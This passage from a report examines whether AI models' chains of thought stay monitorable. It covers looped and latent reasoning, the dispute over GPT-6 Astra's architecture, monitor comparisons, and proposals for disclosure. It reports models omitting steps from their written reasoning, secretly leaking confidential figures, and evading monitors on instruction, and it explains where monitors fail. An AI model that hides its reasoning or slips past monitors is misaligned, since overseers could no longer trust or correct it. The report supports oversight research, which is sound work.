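Within a block, however, the final text can omit a step that the answer depends on. In one example, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some attempts, it first wrote the 3, used it to calculate later terms, then replaced it with "Gold". Someone who saved the intermediate drafts could still find the 3, because DiffusionGemma's vectors stay close to words.

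If a model writes drafts in words, its developer can preserve much of its monitorability by keeping the drafts and checking that they remain readable. Coconut and CODI produce no such drafts, so an overseer has to decode their vectors first.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Most of the latent reasoning models in these studies are small research models. The question of how well monitoring works became more urgent on September 1, 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes a token. As Hashim recounts, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if the report was true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within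 a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Both men had helped write Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper on preserving readable chains of thought. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the paper asked developers to report changes of this kind. According to Fortune (2026), several OpenAI researchers accused The Information of causing undue alarm, because OpenAI had limited its use of looping.

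Limited looping is very different from replacing written reasoning with vectors. A 60-layer model that runs all its layers twice for each token performs 120 layers of computation before it has to write something, however long the task is. A 60-layer model that produces 1,000 latent thoughts in a row can perform 60,000 layers of computation before it writes a word. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay from September 2026, similarly argues that Astra has no hidden state that builds up without limit over a whole task, and that extra loops on the same token presumably stop helping at some point.

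Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, adds that looping does not itself suppress a chain of thought. It lets a model do more computation between tokens, as a larger model can. This is a good reply to the claim that Astra reasons in neuralese, but not to the worry about later models, because a developer that has made looping work can add more loops if this improves performance, and outsiders may not find out.

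OpenAI's tests show that a model can become harder to monitor without much extra depth. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol using three monitors. One gets only the chain of thought, one gets only the model's actions and output, and one gets everything. Astra generally scored lower than Sol with the chain-of-thought monitor and the monitor that got everything, and higher with the monitor that got only actions and output.

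Astra got the lower scores mainly because it wrote shorter and less informative chains, and sometimes none. Most of the difference disappeared among longer chains, but in a few tests Astra's reasoning was still less clear or less faithful. Not all of the higher scores for actions are encouraging. In one test, both models secretly leaked confidential figures as instructed, and Astra scored better partly because it hid them less skilfully.

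The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how well Astra solves competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Astra's time horizon, the length of problem it gets right half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. If most of the increase is real, we can infer little from "within a factor of two of GPT-4" about how much Astra can do without writing.

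OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra sometimes succeeded, mainly on tasks that required little written reasoning. Monitors that could see its actions did much better than those that read only its chain of thought. On mathematics problems that Astra could solve only by reasoning in writing, a monitor that saw everything always caught it secretly working on them. This supports Korbak and colleagues' view that a chain of thought is most dependable when the model needs it.

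Outside overseers have less information, because they can't always see a model's chain of thought even when it is readable. AISI found that the summaries of Astra's reasoning that OpenAI gives users were missing for up to 80 percent of the steps in some long simulated cyberattacks.

### Pretraining, architecture and rewards

The system card doesn't separate the effect of looping from the other changes between Sol and Astra. A November 2026 OpenAI study by Wang, Low and colleagues looked at several possible causes. Better pretraining and some architecture changes helped models reason without writing, and reinforcement learning and model-written training data could increase their control over their chain of thought.

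Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down, and one that can control its chain of thought may never use that ability to mislead anyone.

Avoiding latent reasoning will not be enough to keep models monitorable, because pretraining also helps models reason silently. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models which predict text better can consistently do more without a chain of thought. draganover asks every leading developer to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. Developers can hardly avoid this source of silent reasoning, since they build better models partly by improving text prediction, but they can still choose whether to add more through architecture.

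In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. But in December, AISI reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

The best way to isolate the effect of looping would be to train two models on the same data, one with loops and one without, until they were equally capable. If the looped model had lower g-mean² scores, the architecture would be the cause. Only a developer could afford this experiment at Astra's scale, but smaller versions would show how the effect grows with the number of loops.

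### What developers could disclose

The argument over Astra began with an anonymous source, and OpenAI answered it with a comparison to a model whose architecture it had not disclosed at release. A week later, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out how AI companies could give the public better evidence. It asks them to do three things:

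1. Report how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, and whether their models can communicate with each other in vectors.
2. Share their evidence about monitorability, and let outside experts check it and run tests of their own.
3. Publish a policy that defines which architectures cause concern, what evidence would show that one is acceptable, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability.

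For the first report, Redwood Research suggests using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation between points that people can read. Companies could give it as a multiple of the same measure for a model with public weights. Outside evaluators could interview employees instead of inspecting the architecture, and employees would have a way to report false claims to the evaluators.

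The proposal also covers unreleased models that are at least as capable as the best public models were six months earlier. A company would have to report a worrying architecture while it was still a prototype and easier to abandon. The outside reviews would take place about every six months.

The tests would include attempts to make a model misbehave without revealing it in its chain of thought. Testers would start with simple instructions and then train the model to do this, because a model that was only instructed might hide what it can do. They would also study misconduct from real use, which would supply the natural cases missing from Ramjee's experiment, and check how much of the planning appeared in the chain of thought.

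Companies may object that such reports would help their competitors. Redwood Research accepts that the reports would reveal some intellectual property but argues that the public interest matters more. Reporting an approximate multiple reveals less, but rivals would still learn from a sudden rise that a company had found a use for recurrence. A company could lose an advantage if it reported this and its competitors did not, so the proposal would work better as a shared rule than as a voluntary promise.

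A more serious objection is that opaque serial depth could falsely reassure people. Astra's depth is reportedly within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet its monitorability fell and its time horizon without written reasoning was more than eight times Sol's. The measure also depends on what we judge people can read. For example, DiffusionGemma's depth is close to Gemma 4's only if its intermediate vectors count as readable. A company would have an incentive to count its vectors as readable, and later training could make them unreadable without changing the reported depth.

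Redwood Research describes depth as an incomplete proxy and suggests comparing a model's ability without a chain of thought to its overall ability instead. If its ability without a chain of thought grows unusually fast, the model is probably doing more of its reasoning outside its chain of thought, whatever the cause. This comparison would have given a clearer warning about Astra than depth did. Depth is still worth reporting as an early warning because it is known before training, but only alongside direct tests of monitorability.

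Those tests need independent testers with access to a model's internals. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. If the assessors can examine unreleased architectures and publish what they find, the arrangement could provide much of the review that Redwood Research asks for.
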